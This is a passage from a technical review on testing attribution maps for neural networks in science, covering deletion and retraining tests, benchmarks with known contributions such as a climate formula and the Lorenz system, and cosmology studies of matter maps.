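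Both tests need a fill value, and as with occlusion, the result depends on which value is used. A network that estimates a number has no confidence score that should fall, so the natural measure is the absolute change in its output. In the two-pixel example, with f = u_A + u_B, filling with zero changes the output by 5 for pixel B and by 1 for pixel A. Filling with the mean of 50,004 counts changes it by 0.30 for B and by 3.70 for A. The zero fill therefore favours a map that ranks B first, while the mean fill favours one that ranks A first. A zero fill also favours maps with a zero baseline, because both the map and the test compare each pixel with zero.

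Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels, which keeps the altered images closer to the training data. Astronomical images also need small masking steps. In the earlier image, the star and galaxy cover only 0.6% of the pixels, so masking 1% at once can remove both. Masking 10, 30, 100 and then 300 pixels is much more informative.

Researchers usually compare the deletion curve with one for pixels removed in random order, but that baseline is too easy to beat when most pixels are empty sky. Removing pixels in order of brightness is a harder comparison. If the attribution map does no better, the test provides no evidence that the map contains more information than the image itself.

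### Retraining after removal

Deleting pixels may change a network's output only because the altered image is unlike those it was trained on. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) is designed to avoid this problem. The researcher masks the highest-scoring pixels in all images, trains a new network on the masked images, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. A much larger fall in accuracy suggests that the highest-scoring pixels were informative. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but it requires a lot of computation. Testing three explanation methods at five levels of removal with five seeds takes 75 training runs, plus those for random removal.

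Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR does not test an explanation of the original network, because the new network can learn to use other pixels. The new network can also learn from the shape of the mask. If a map highlights an entire galaxy, removing those pixels leaves a hole with the galaxy's size and shape. Filling the hole with realistic sky makes it harder for the network to use that shape.

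Their objection is convincing when the question is what a particular network used. ROAR is better suited to finding which parts of the data contain useful information.

### Agreement between methods

Getting a similar result from a second method is not always a reason to trust a map more, because some methods perform nearly the same calculation, as the basic rule of LRP and input×gradient do in plain ReLU networks. If a model only adds up separate contributions from its pixels, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion must also agree when they share a baseline, even a badly chosen one.

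Disagreement is just as hard to interpret when the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, baseline and treatment of missing features, then recomputing both maps with more steps or samples. Researchers should describe the difference as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

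Brightness can also make two explanation maps agree. Suppose each map has a correlation of 0.9 with the logarithm of the image, and the maps have a correlation of 0.81 with each other. Their partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of log brightness, is zero, so these correlations give no evidence that the maps agree on anything else.

### When evaluation metrics disagree

Different tests may favour different explanation methods. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 methods using 20 metrics for faithfulness, stability and simplicity. Varying the networks and datasets as well gave 7,560 combinations. The data included photographs, retinal scans, satellite images and three-dimensional shapes.

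One study tested, for each method, whether the metrics ranked it more similarly than chance would. On images, they did so in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, input×gradient, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, but in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, expected gradients and the SHAP version of DeepLIFT. Some of the other 73% of cases for the first four methods may also be real agreement, since a test on a handful of metrics can easily miss it. Still, a researcher who reports only one metric could often have reached a different ranking with another.

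The simplicity metrics almost always agreed with each other, but they rated class activation maps as more complex than scattered pixel maps. Klein and colleagues consider this rating misleading because the metrics treat each pixel separately, regardless of whether the highlighted pixels form a compact region. Metrics can therefore agree without measuring the right thing.

They recommend ranking methods on many metrics and reporting the average rank and its spread. Expected gradients did best overall, which is a reason to try it on scientific data, but Gevaert and colleagues found that results on one dataset do not necessarily carry over to another.

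### Equally accurate networks, different maps

A map can pass every test and still describe only one of several ways to solve a problem. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. For each network, they trained ten versions of a small final part and left the rest unchanged.

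Grad-CAM maps from versions of the same network were very similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. This is a weaker test than the one by Woerl and colleagues, because most of each network never changed. Maps from different networks agreed much less, even when the networks were about equally accurate. With a method that masks small patches, correlations between maps from different networks were close to zero, except for one pair of closely related networks, which reached 0.35.

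The networks did not all rely on the same information. That closely related pair predicted people's authenticity ratings only to the extent that the ratings followed image quality. With the effect of quality removed, the pair's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.03 or less, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other networks. The maps may therefore differ because the networks themselves work differently. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a map from an accurate network is weak evidence of how people make the same judgement.

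The same caution applies to physical data, since Engel and colleagues' two redshift networks gave conflicting infrared attributions. If a scientific conclusion depends on a map, it is worth training at least one network with a different architecture and one with a different input transform, then comparing all the maps in the same units.

### A reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. The right-hand column adds what wide-range data require.

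| Item | What to report | What to add for wide-range data |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training data and the output explained | Input transform and its constants |
| R2 | Definition of a feature and display of the map | Raw or model units, colour limits |
| R3 | Baseline | Its value in physical units |
| R4 | Treatment of missing features | Fill value and its noise |
| R5 | Path or sampling plan | Units of the path, spacing of the steps |
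| R6 | Properties the method satisfies | Whether they survive a change of units |
| R7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Errors in each intensity band |
| R8 | Result of a randomisation test | Signed linear and rank correlations in each band |
| R9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Comparison with ranking by brightness |
| R10 | Known problems that may apply | Clipped pixels, off-distribution inputs |

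For R1, classifiers need particular care. Woerl and colleagues show that the gradient of a class probability approaches zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so a map of a very confident prediction may be almost blank. It is usually better to explain the score before it is converted to a probability.

The full report can be as short as one paragraph, as in Sarpong and Commey's example for an image classifier. Their example includes 200 integration steps, an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps, and an insertion score of 0.74. However, it doesn't include an insertion score for a random order of pixels, so 0.74 is difficult to judge.

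The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and it sets no pass marks. Under R7, studies should report the random seeds of the explanation method, but they don't have to retrain the network. Given how much maps varied between the copies trained by Woerl and colleagues, studies that draw scientific conclusions should also report how many networks they trained and how much the maps differed.

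## How do the methods score where the right answer is known?

Researchers can also test the methods on data generated from a formula in which the contribution of every input is known. They train a network on the data until its predictions are nearly perfect, then compare each method's map with the known contributions. The comparison is fair only if the network has learned the same formula. If it reaches the same predictions in another way, even a map that accurately describes the network will differ from the known contributions, so a low score can come from the method or from the network.

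### A climate formula with known contributions

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*, imitated a common climate task, predicting a regional quantity from a map of sea surface temperatures. They generated a million artificial maps of 458 grid points each. Every value is an anomaly, meaning the departure from the normal temperature for that place and season, and the points are correlated as in real observations. The output is a sum of separate functions, one for each point:

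F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each Cᵢ consists of straight segments with five break points and random slopes, and passes through zero at xᵢ = 0. Because no point interacts with another, the true contribution of point i is exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). This holds for a baseline of zero, which here means normal temperatures. (The same group, Mamalakis and colleagues, later compared baselines with the temperature network described earlier.)

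A network with six hidden layers learned from 900,000 of the maps and explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the remaining outputs. Linear regression explained only 65%. The maps had these average correlations with the true contributions:

| Model | Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Input×gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion of single points, basic LRP rule | About 0.8 |
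| Network | Gradient, SmoothGrad | About 0 |
| Linear regression | Input×gradient | About 0.55 |

The α1β0 rule of LRP did worse than the basic rule because it mixed up positive and negative contributions. In one example, it gave the whole Atlantic a positive score, although the Atlantic lowered the output.

Gradients score near zero here because they measure sensitivity. If two points both have a slope of 2, and one is a degree too warm and the other a degree too cold, their gradients are equal but their contributions are +2 and −2. The result also depends on the position of zero. For a linear formula with random slopes that average zero, the expected correlation between gradients and contributions is

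m/√(m² + s²)

where m is the mean of the inputs and s their standard deviation. For anomalies, m is zero and so is the correlation. For log counts with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, as in the two-pixel example, the correlation would be 0.83. The same method could therefore look useless or good depending on how the data are encoded.

For some of the methods, the scores of 0.8 also reflect the network's errors more than the method's. If the network had learned F exactly, integrated gradients and occlusion would have recovered every contribution perfectly. Input×gradient would still have made errors, because it uses only the slope of the last segment. Yet it scored equally well, so the network's errors probably hide the difference.

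### Circles and squares

The ranking changed when the group tested a convolutional network. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) describes a network trained to decide whether circular or square frames cover more area in an image of 65 × 65 pixels, each with a value of 0 or 1. With a blank image as the baseline, every pixel of a circular frame is evidence for "circles" and every pixel of a square frame is evidence against it. After training on 450,000 images, the network classified slightly more than 99% of the test images correctly.

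In the examples shown, input×gradient, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP had correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 with the known answer, and the α1β0 rule had only 0.1 to 0.2. A combination of LRP rules did best, with 0.8 to 0.9. It uses α1β0 in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the later ones. Its smooth maps may have had an advantage, because all pixels of a frame count equally in the known answer. If a network told squares from circles by their corners, a faithful map would highlight the corners and score lower.

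The researchers also repeated the constant-shift experiment, which gave the frames a value of 0 and the background −1. Input×gradient, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and most LRP rules, including the winning combination, gave very different maps from before, most of which highlighted only the outlines of the frames. The maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Deep SHAP barely changed. A high benchmark score therefore applies only to the encoding used in that benchmark.

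### Correlated inputs

Neighbouring points on a map often have similar values, which gives a network several ways to make the same predictions. Suppose two neighbours always have the same value x and the true formula is 2x₁. A network that learns x₁ + x₂ predicts equally well, but a faithful explanation map of that network gives x to each neighbour instead of 2x to the first and 0 to the second.

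In 2025, researchers extended the climate benchmark to measure this effect. They strengthened the correlations in steps to make nine versions of the data, and trained networks on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million maps from each version. They trained ten networks for each combination, differing only in their random starting weights, for a total of 360. They then used input×gradient and KernelSHAP to explain each network's predictions on 100 validation maps.

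With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlations did not lower the average agreement with the true contributions. At first they raised it, probably because the task became easier. But agreement varied much more from case to case, and this variation rose sharply at the sixth of the nine correlation levels. With a million training maps, the explanations stayed close to the true contributions at every level.

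Results on faithfulness tests hardly changed as the correlations grew, which suggests that the networks had learned different formulas and that the methods described them correctly. Grouping the points into 2 × 2 blocks brought the maps much closer to the truth, as expected from the example with two neighbours, where the total for the pair is 2x in both networks. Adding up the scores of single points worked as well as calculating a score for each block directly.

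Maps that agreed across networks also tended to agree with the right answer, which supports retraining the network and comparing maps as a check when the right answer is unknown. KernelSHAP needed 10,000 model evaluations per map, because with 1,000 or 5,000 its scores changed from one run to the next.

However, the benchmark may understate the problem. Unrealistic combinations of inputs do no harm in an additive formula, because each input contributes separately. But in a formula such as u_A × u_B, replacing one of two correlated inputs could change the output in ways that no real image would.

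### Three families of methods on the Lorenz system

The known answer can also come from physics. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz system mentioned at the beginning, whose three variables follow these equations:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system traces a path shaped like butterfly wings. It circles in one wing, or lobe, for a while and then crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny change in the starting point determines which lobe comes next. A network with three hidden layers took the current values of x, y and z and predicted their values 0.25 time units later. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999 on test data.

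Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate the correct sensitivities without the network. They used a tangent-linear model, a standard tool in weather forecasting that tracks how a small change in the starting state grows during the forecast. From it they built a separate reference for each family of methods:

| Family | Methods | Reference from the equations | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
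| Sensitivity | Gradient | Sensitivity at the current state | How would the forecast respond to a small change? |
| Implicit baseline | Input×gradient, LRP | Sensitivity times the current state | How much does each current value contribute, relative to a reference fixed by the method? |
| Explicit baseline | Integrated gradients, Shapley values | Sensitivity averaged along a path from the mean state, times the distance | Why does this forecast differ from the one for the mean state? |

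Each family agreed best with its own reference. Apart from the α1β0 rule, score sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Sign agreement was less informative, at 0.90 to 1.00 for matching references and 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. This pattern is partly built in, because each reference uses the same formula as its family, with the physical sensitivities in place of the network's. Still, it shows that a gradient map and an integrated-gradients map can both be right while looking quite different.

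Methods within a family can differ too. With signs included, input×gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with two LRP rules, ε and γ, but only 0.68 with α1β0. The ε rule adds a small constant to the basic rule's denominator, and the γ rule gives positive contributions extra weight. The α1β0 version used that rule in just one layer and ε in all the others, so changing the rule in a single layer considerably altered the explanation.

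### Good forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

The explanations matched the physics less well within the lobes, where the forecasts were best, than near the crossing.

Higgs and colleagues attribute this to how errors grow. Within a lobe, neighbouring states stay close together, so a network can forecast well even with the wrong sensitivities, and training has little error to correct. Near the crossing, the forecast depends strongly on one direction of change, and a network that has not learned this direction will often predict the wrong lobe. Forecasts are still less accurate there because small errors grow quickly.

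A network can predict values accurately and still have the wrong slope. Suppose the true relation is 0.5x and the network has learned 0.5x + 0.01 sin(100x). Its predictions are never off by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the gradient sometimes has the wrong sign.

To test this hypothesis, the researchers measured how strongly a single direction dominated the sensitivities at each point. Where one direction dominated more, six of the seven methods produced explanations closer to their matching references, with rank correlations between dominance and error of −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast errors were slightly larger at those points (rank correlation 0.23), so better forecasts cannot account for the better explanations.

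The error measure may explain part of the pattern. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the explanation and the reference, so the same absolute mistake produces a larger error where sensitivities are weak, as they are within the lobes. For example, if the true sensitivities are (10, 0) and the network's are (10, 1), the error is 0.005. If the true sensitivities are (1, 0) and the network's are (1, 1), the error is 0.29.

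For gradient maps, any mismatch must come from the network, because software calculates its gradient exactly. Higgs and colleagues call the Lorenz system a best case, since it has only three variables and its sensitivities are known exactly. The same comparison is possible for real weather models, although their equations are only approximate. In one example from Higgs and colleagues, an AI model and a physical model were both most sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture for the storm Xynthia. In their other example, the AI weather model GraphCast was about ten times too sensitive to moisture compared with a conventional model.

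### Changing one property of a simulated lens

With a simulator, researchers can also test a network without an attribution map, by changing one property of an object and seeing how the output changes. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2022) did this with two networks that had helped find about 500 likely gravitational lenses. In such a lens, a galaxy's mass bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or a ring. The radius of the ring is called the Einstein radius.

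Both networks learned from about 150,000 simulated lenses. Network A's non-lens examples were all elliptical galaxies, while Network B's were a random selection of real objects. The researchers sorted test images by one property at a time, or altered them step by step, and recorded the average score for the correct answer.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Colour | With random changes of about 50% in the brightness of each band, accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 75% |
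| Sharpness | Scores fell when images were blurrier than the training images, and also when they were sharper |
| Einstein radius | Almost no effect between 1.0 and 2.7 arcseconds |
| Brightness of the distant galaxy | Clearly worse results for galaxies fainter than about magnitude 21.5 |
| Added noise | Network A became unsure, while Network B became confident that there was no lens |
| Hidden ring of pixels | The largest effect came from hiding the region 1.3 to 2.1 arcseconds from the centre, where arcs typically appear |

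The result for sharpness suggests that the search may have missed some lenses. The training images had a typical blur of about 1 arcsecond, but the search images were sharper, at about 0.8 arcseconds. Training on a wider range of sharpness could prevent such misses.

A saliency map could not have revealed this problem because it cannot show whether the network depends on sharpness or colour. Grad-CAM highlighted the central galaxy and its ring, as expected. Jacobs and colleagues question how useful such maps are for science because they show only where something matters, usually at low resolution, and do not quantify a network's biases. The highlighted areas were also wider than the region that mattered most. When the researchers hid a disk with a radius of 2 arcseconds, Network A's average score for lenses fell to 0.12.

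Their approach also has limits. It tests only properties the researcher thinks of, and this study varied them one at a time, not in combination. The random colour changes did not represent real galaxies, and the study filled hidden regions with zeros, which causes the problems described for occlusion. Even so, for a question about a physical property, varying that property is more direct than interpreting a heatmap.

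### Why a good score may not carry over

The climate benchmark inputs and the standardised Lorenz data both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the frame images contain only zeros and ones. A method can do well on all three and still fail on data with a high dynamic range.

One example is the earlier calculation of integrated gradients for log₁₀(1 + count), with 50 steps in raw counts. For pixels with 9, 99, 999, 9,999 and 99,999 counts, the correct scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the calculated scores are 1.00, 1.95, 2.45, 2.54 and 2.55. A benchmark with values up to 9 would show no error, but at 99,999 counts the calculated score is only about half the correct one.

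Benchmarks can also favour one baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small models with known contributions, measures those contributions from zero by default because people usually consider zero neutral. A method that measures them from the sky background instead would lose points for the difference in baseline.

The additive recipe would also work for wide-range data. A researcher could draw pixel counts from a long-tailed distribution and define the output as the sum of Cᵢ(log₁₀(1 + xᵢ)). The researcher would then know each pixel's true contribution relative to an empty pixel, whether a method works in counts or in logarithms. The methods should again be compared separately within each intensity band.

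### A faint signal beside a bright star

Many astronomers will want to know whether a method can still find a faint signal near a much brighter source. In *Systematic analysis of jellyfish galaxy candidates in Fornax, Antlia, and Hydra* (2024), Grad-CAM highlighted a bright neighbouring source instead of the central galaxy. According to the paper, this suggests that the neighbour had influenced the network's search for similar images. That may be true, but Grad-CAM can also highlight bright sources that a network ignores, and real images alone are not enough to tell which happened here.

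Several published tests plant a signal at a known place. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, provides software that adds a short feature to a background time series and records its position. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places small shapes on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, which is difficult for coarse heatmaps. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) adds artefacts to photographs of birds. These tests do not seem to vary the brightness of an irrelevant source over several orders of magnitude, but a researcher with a basic image simulator could do so:

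1. Simulate a sky with an average of 10 counts per pixel and realistic counting noise.
2. Add a small signal of 20 counts per pixel to half of the images, at random positions. The network has to detect whether it is present.
3. Add a star to most images, whether or not they contain the signal. Its position is random, and its brightness is 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times that of the signal.
4. Train the network on all these images together, so that no brightness is unfamiliar, and check that it is equally accurate at every brightness.
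5. Replace the star with fresh sky in some test images. If the output barely changes, the network ignores the star.
6. Compute the attribution maps and add up the absolute scores in two equal areas, one around the signal and one around the star. Record the signal's share of the total for each brightness.

A map of random noise would give the signal a share of about 50%. If the network ignores the star, a good method should give a share close to 100% at every brightness. The table shows what to expect for the earlier Grad-CAM example, in which a feature map copies the input and the output depends only on pixel A, with 9 counts:

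| Brightness of the star relative to the signal | Grad-CAM, log input | Grad-CAM, raw counts | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 34% | 9% | 100% |
| 100 | 25% | 1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 0.01% | 100% |

Replacing the star in step 5 is essential, because an object can be irrelevant to the task and still affect the network. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) trained networks on images with an uninformative patch and found non-zero gradients on the patch. This means that the networks did respond to the patch, at least slightly, although the paper calls such maps untruthful.

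Sometimes a network needs an object that contains no signal. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus stray light, s + d, and another contains only the stray light, d. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so the second pixel matters. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), LRP and two other methods gave a region of pure distraction much more importance than a region of pure signal. This may accurately describe a model that subtracts the distraction. In the star test, keeping the star's glow away from the signal avoids this ambiguity.

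If the two overlap, the researcher has to decide which pixels belong to the signal. *Optimising and comparing source extraction tools using objective segmentation quality criteria* (2020) first assigned each pixel to the source that supplied most of its light, which erased faint sources near bright ones. It fixed this by also considering what share of a source's own light fell on the pixel.

Running the test in reverse, with a bright signal and a faint irrelevant source, is also useful. A raw-unit gradient map tends to highlight faint pixels whatever the network has learned, so it could pass the original test by accident.

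## What happened when cosmologists applied these methods to maps of matter?

Cosmologists train neural networks to estimate the universe's average matter density (Ωm) and how strongly that matter clumps (σ8) from maps of matter. Since 2020, several groups have studied which parts of the maps these networks use. Some computed attribution maps, and others trained new networks on maps with certain regions removed, so the two approaches can be compared on similar data.

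### Convergence maps

Dark matter is invisible, but its gravity bends the light of galaxies behind it and slightly distorts their images. From many such distortions, astronomers calculate the convergence κ, which measures how much matter lies along each line of sight compared with the average. κ is zero where the amount of matter is average, negative along lines of sight through voids, and positive, with sharp peaks, along those through halos. Because a line of sight can't contain less than zero matter, the negative values have a lower limit, while the positive values form a long tail.

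Real convergence maps are noisy because galaxies have different shapes even without distortion. In *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*, Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020) studied a network on simulated maps with and without this noise. The 512 × 512 pixel maps came from 101 simulated universes with different values of Ωm and σ8. Without noise, κ typically differed from zero by about 0.012. The noise added a scatter of about 0.015, so it was stronger than the signal in a typical pixel.

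The network was worth explaining because it extracted information that standard methods had missed. Adding its estimates to a combination of three common statistics narrowed the range of plausible values for Ωm and σ8 by about 20%.

### Seven methods, one network

Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues first applied seven attribution methods to the same network and the same matter map. They then ran the randomisation test, comparing each method's attribution map with the one it produced for a fully random network.

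| Method | Where the trained network's scores were high | Linear correlation with random network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Around local minima of κ | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Input×gradient | Around local minima of κ | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| LRP-ε | Almost the same as input×gradient | −0.011 | −0.004 |
| Guided Backprop | Around peaks | 0.152 | −0.025 |
| LRP-αβ | Around peaks | 0.463 | 0.173 |
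| Deep Taylor decomposition | Around peaks | 0.882 | 0.989 |
| Deconvnet | Checkerboard pattern, little relation to κ | −0.731 | −0.675 |

The methods give conflicting results on whether voids or halos matter more. Used alone, deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the layers much as LRP does, would have produced a clear map of the halos, but that map was almost the same for a network that had learned nothing. Deconvnet's map changed sign with random weights but kept much of its pattern, so it also reveals little about what the network learned.

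The researchers accepted only the gradient and input×gradient. They rejected LRP-ε because its correlation of −0.011 was statistically significant (p = 0.000 to three decimals). This seems too strict, because a correlation of −0.011 means that one map accounts for about 0.01% of the variation in the other. LRP-ε was also nearly identical to input×gradient, which passed.

The p-value is so small because the calculation treated every pixel as independent. With n independent pixels, chance produces correlations of about 1/√n, which is the standard error. For 512 × 512 pixels this is 0.002, so the observed correlation of −0.011 is more than five standard errors from zero. The p-values for the other methods are consistent with the same assumption. But the researchers had smoothed the maps over several pixels, and neighbouring scores are probably related too. If each block of 6 × 6 pixels contained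 only one independent score, the standard error would be 0.012, and −0.011 would be within one standard error of zero.

With enough pixels, even a tiny correlation becomes statistically significant. The size of the correlation is more informative, and is best compared with the correlations between maps from several random networks.

### Adding up scores by convergence

Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues examined where the scores lay across many maps. They sorted pixels into 20 bins by κ, squared each pixel's score so that positive and negative scores could not cancel, and summed the squares in each bin. They did this for both outputs, Ωm and σ8, and combined the results. The table shows the share of the total in different regions.

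| Maps | Region | Gradient | Input×gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | κ below zero | 86% | 83% |
| With noise | κ below zero | 13% | 2% |
| With noise | κ more than three times its typical size | 36% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 69% as the lower figure for maps without noise. The results section and the conclusions both support 83%, so the abstract is probably wrong.

According to these figures, voids dominate without noise and halos dominate with it. The change is large and appears for both the gradient and input×gradient, so it is not a side effect of the method. It also agrees with evidence that doesn't rely on attribution maps. With noise added, the network's estimates correlated more closely with the number of high peaks, although the correlations stayed below 0.4.

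The exact percentages are less reliable. The rise from 36% to 68% in the last row comes entirely from multiplying the gradient by κ. After squaring, a pixel where κ is three times its typical size scores nine times as high as a pixel where κ is typical, even if the network responds equally to both.

The same multiplication forces every score to zero at κ = 0, creating a dip that Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues call an artefact. A pixel with κ = 0 has an average amount of matter behind it, rather than none, and the network may respond strongly to a change there. The dip makes extreme κ values look more important by comparison.

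Squaring the scores also gives more weight to the largest ones. Suppose one pixel scores 10 and 100 others score 1 each. The single pixel accounts for 50% of the sum of squares but only 9% of the sum of absolute scores. In the randomisation test, the near-zero correlations for input×gradient evidently come from signed scores. Squared scores, like absolute scores, keep a trace of the input, so that result doesn't fully apply to them. If κ followed a normal distribution and the gradients were pure noise, two maps of squared scores for the same image would still have a correlation of 0.25.

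A bin's total score depends on how many pixels it contains. Without noise, the highest scores per pixel were at the two ends of the range, especially the negative end. But such pixels are rare, so the largest totals came from less extreme values. A useful summary includes each bin's total score, score per pixel, and share of pixels.

The high share for voids may also reflect sensitivity rather than contribution. A logarithm makes raw-unit gradients larger in voids, and a network can learn a similar response without one. For example, if a network responds to the logarithm of κ + 0.03, the squared gradient is 81 times as large at κ = −0.02 as at κ = 0.06. Strong noise would make this response useless by hiding the small differences between voids. This could explain part of the shift towards halos, although nobody seems to have tested it.

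### Noisy values and true values

When the maps are noisy, sorting pixels by κ also requires choosing between the noisy value and the true value. In the maps of Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues, the signal accounts for about 40% of the variance. If we assume for simplicity that signal and noise both follow normal distributions, a pixel with a noisy value of 0.05 has a true value of only 0.02 on average. Many pixels that look like extreme voids or halos are therefore fairly ordinary places where the noise is large.

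Golshan and Bayer (2024), in *Massive νs through the CNN lens*, compared both ways of sorting. Neutrinos, very light particles, slightly smooth the distribution of matter if they have mass. The researchers trained networks to distinguish simulated convergence maps with massless neutrinos from maps in which the three types of neutrino have a total mass of 0.1 electronvolts. They then calculated integrated gradients and averaged the logarithm of the absolute scores in each range of κ.

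When the cosmologists sorted pixels by their noisy values, the scores were high at both ends of the range, much as they were without noise. When they sorted the same scores by the pixels' true values, most of the pattern disappeared. The networks still responded to extreme pixels, but noise had produced many of those extremes. Noise affected voids more than halos because the true values in voids are closer to zero.

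Both results are correct. Sorting by noisy values shows which inputs the network responds to, while sorting by true values shows which real structures those inputs correspond to. Claims about voids or halos in the universe require sorting by true values, which is possible only in simulations because the true values of real maps are unknown.

Without noise, Golshan and Bayer found similar scores for voids and halos, with a slight preference for halos, whereas Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues had found a preference for voids. Golshan and Bayer suggest that different regions matter for neutrino mass than for Ωm and σ8. That is plausible, but the studies also summarised their scores differently. Averaging logarithms gives large scores much less weight than adding squares does. For two pixels with scores of 0.01 and 100, the average logarithm corresponds to a score of 1, while the sum of squares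 comes almost entirely from the larger score.

The baseline may also have contributed to the pattern. Golshan and Bayer shifted and scaled their maps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If their baseline was zero, each pixel's score includes its distance from the mean as a factor, so pixels with very high or very low values would tend to score highly whatever the networks had learned.

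Two other results are reasons for caution. The three best networks gave visibly different attribution maps, some of which highlighted voids and others halos. The networks also did little better than guessing once the researchers had matched the two sets of maps in their average power spectrum, which describes how strongly matter clumps on each scale. This suggests that most of the useful information was in the power spectrum, which scores sorted by κ cannot show because it depends on the whole map.

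### What the baseline adds to a density map

Simulations also provide maps of the matter itself, without noise or averaging along a long line of sight. These maps have a much wider range of values than convergence maps. *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* explains networks that estimate Ωm and σ8 from the CAMELS maps of total matter. For Ωm, integrated gradients gave the highest scores to the deepest voids and the densest clusters. Among filaments, the strands of matter that connect halos, thick ones also scored fairly highly but thin ones did not. For σ8, dense regions scored slightly higher than voids.

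Some of this pattern could again come from multiplying by the difference between input and baseline. The paper says the baseline is often zero, white noise or a blank image, but it does not state which one the researchers used. They computed the scores with Captum, a software library whose default baseline is zero.

The size of this difference depends on the input transform. The table shows it for four example pixels, always with a baseline of zero. The values in the last column are based on an assumed average logarithm that corresponds to half the mean density and an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 in the base-10 logarithm.

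| Pixel | Density divided by the mean | Logarithm of the density | Standardised logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep void | 0.1 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| Typical pixel | 0.5 | 11.3 | 0 |
| Filament | 10 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| Halo | 100 | 13.6 | 4.6 |

(The logarithms are for densities in the paper's units, solar masses per square megaparsec with a small correction for the expansion rate of the universe.)

If the network received standardised logarithms, the multiplication alone would highlight voids, filaments and halos, even if the average gradient were the same everywhere. With raw densities, it would highlight only halos. With plain logarithms, the multiplication would make little difference because the factor varies by less than 30%.

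The published maps look most like the last column. The plain gradient, which isn't multiplied by the difference from a baseline, gave less conclusive results. The researchers attribute this to noise and saturated gradients. They may be right, but the multiplication could also have produced the clear pattern. GradientSHAP, a version of expected gradients, agreed closely with integrated gradients, but this is weak evidence because both methods multiply by the difference from a baseline.

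Running Captum without the multiplication, which returns the average gradient along the path, would settle much of this. If voids and clusters still stand out, the network does respond more strongly there. Comparing the original attribution map with a map of the distance from the baseline would also help.

### Retraining without voids or halos

In a stronger test from the same paper, the researchers removed all pixels below or above a chosen density, trained a new network on the altered maps, and measured how well it could still estimate Ωm and σ8. Like Remove and Retrain, the test avoids showing a trained network unfamiliar images, and it needs no baseline.

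An earlier experiment shows why retraining matters. In *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues (2021) trained the kind of network that the later paper set out to explain. When they randomly shuffled the pixels of the test maps, the network could no longer estimate anything, so they concluded that it used the spatial arrangement of matter. This is probably right, but the network might have failed simply because it was not trained on shuffled maps. It also failed on maps with the same density in every pixel, which were just as unlike its training maps.

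For the density cuts, the researchers replaced each removed pixel with a random value drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale between the dataset's lowest and highest densities. They measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a network that always predicts the average.

| What the researchers removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Pixels below about a quarter of the mean density | R² stays close to 1 |
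| Pixels below about twice the mean | R² falls by about 10% |
| Pixels below about five times the mean | R² falls to about 0.8 for Ωm and 0.6 for σ8 |
| Pixels above about half the mean | Almost no loss |
| Pixels above about a quarter of the mean | R² falls by about 10% |
| Pixels above about a tenth of the mean | A large loss |

(The paper is not quite consistent about the upper cuts. The text says that performance levels off at about half the mean density, while a figure caption puts this at a quarter.)

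A network can therefore estimate both parameters almost as well from void-like regions alone as from the whole map, but it also does well without the deepest voids. Both are possible because different regions contain much of the same information. Attribution scores that satisfy completeness don't show this overlap, because they divide a fixed total among the pixels.

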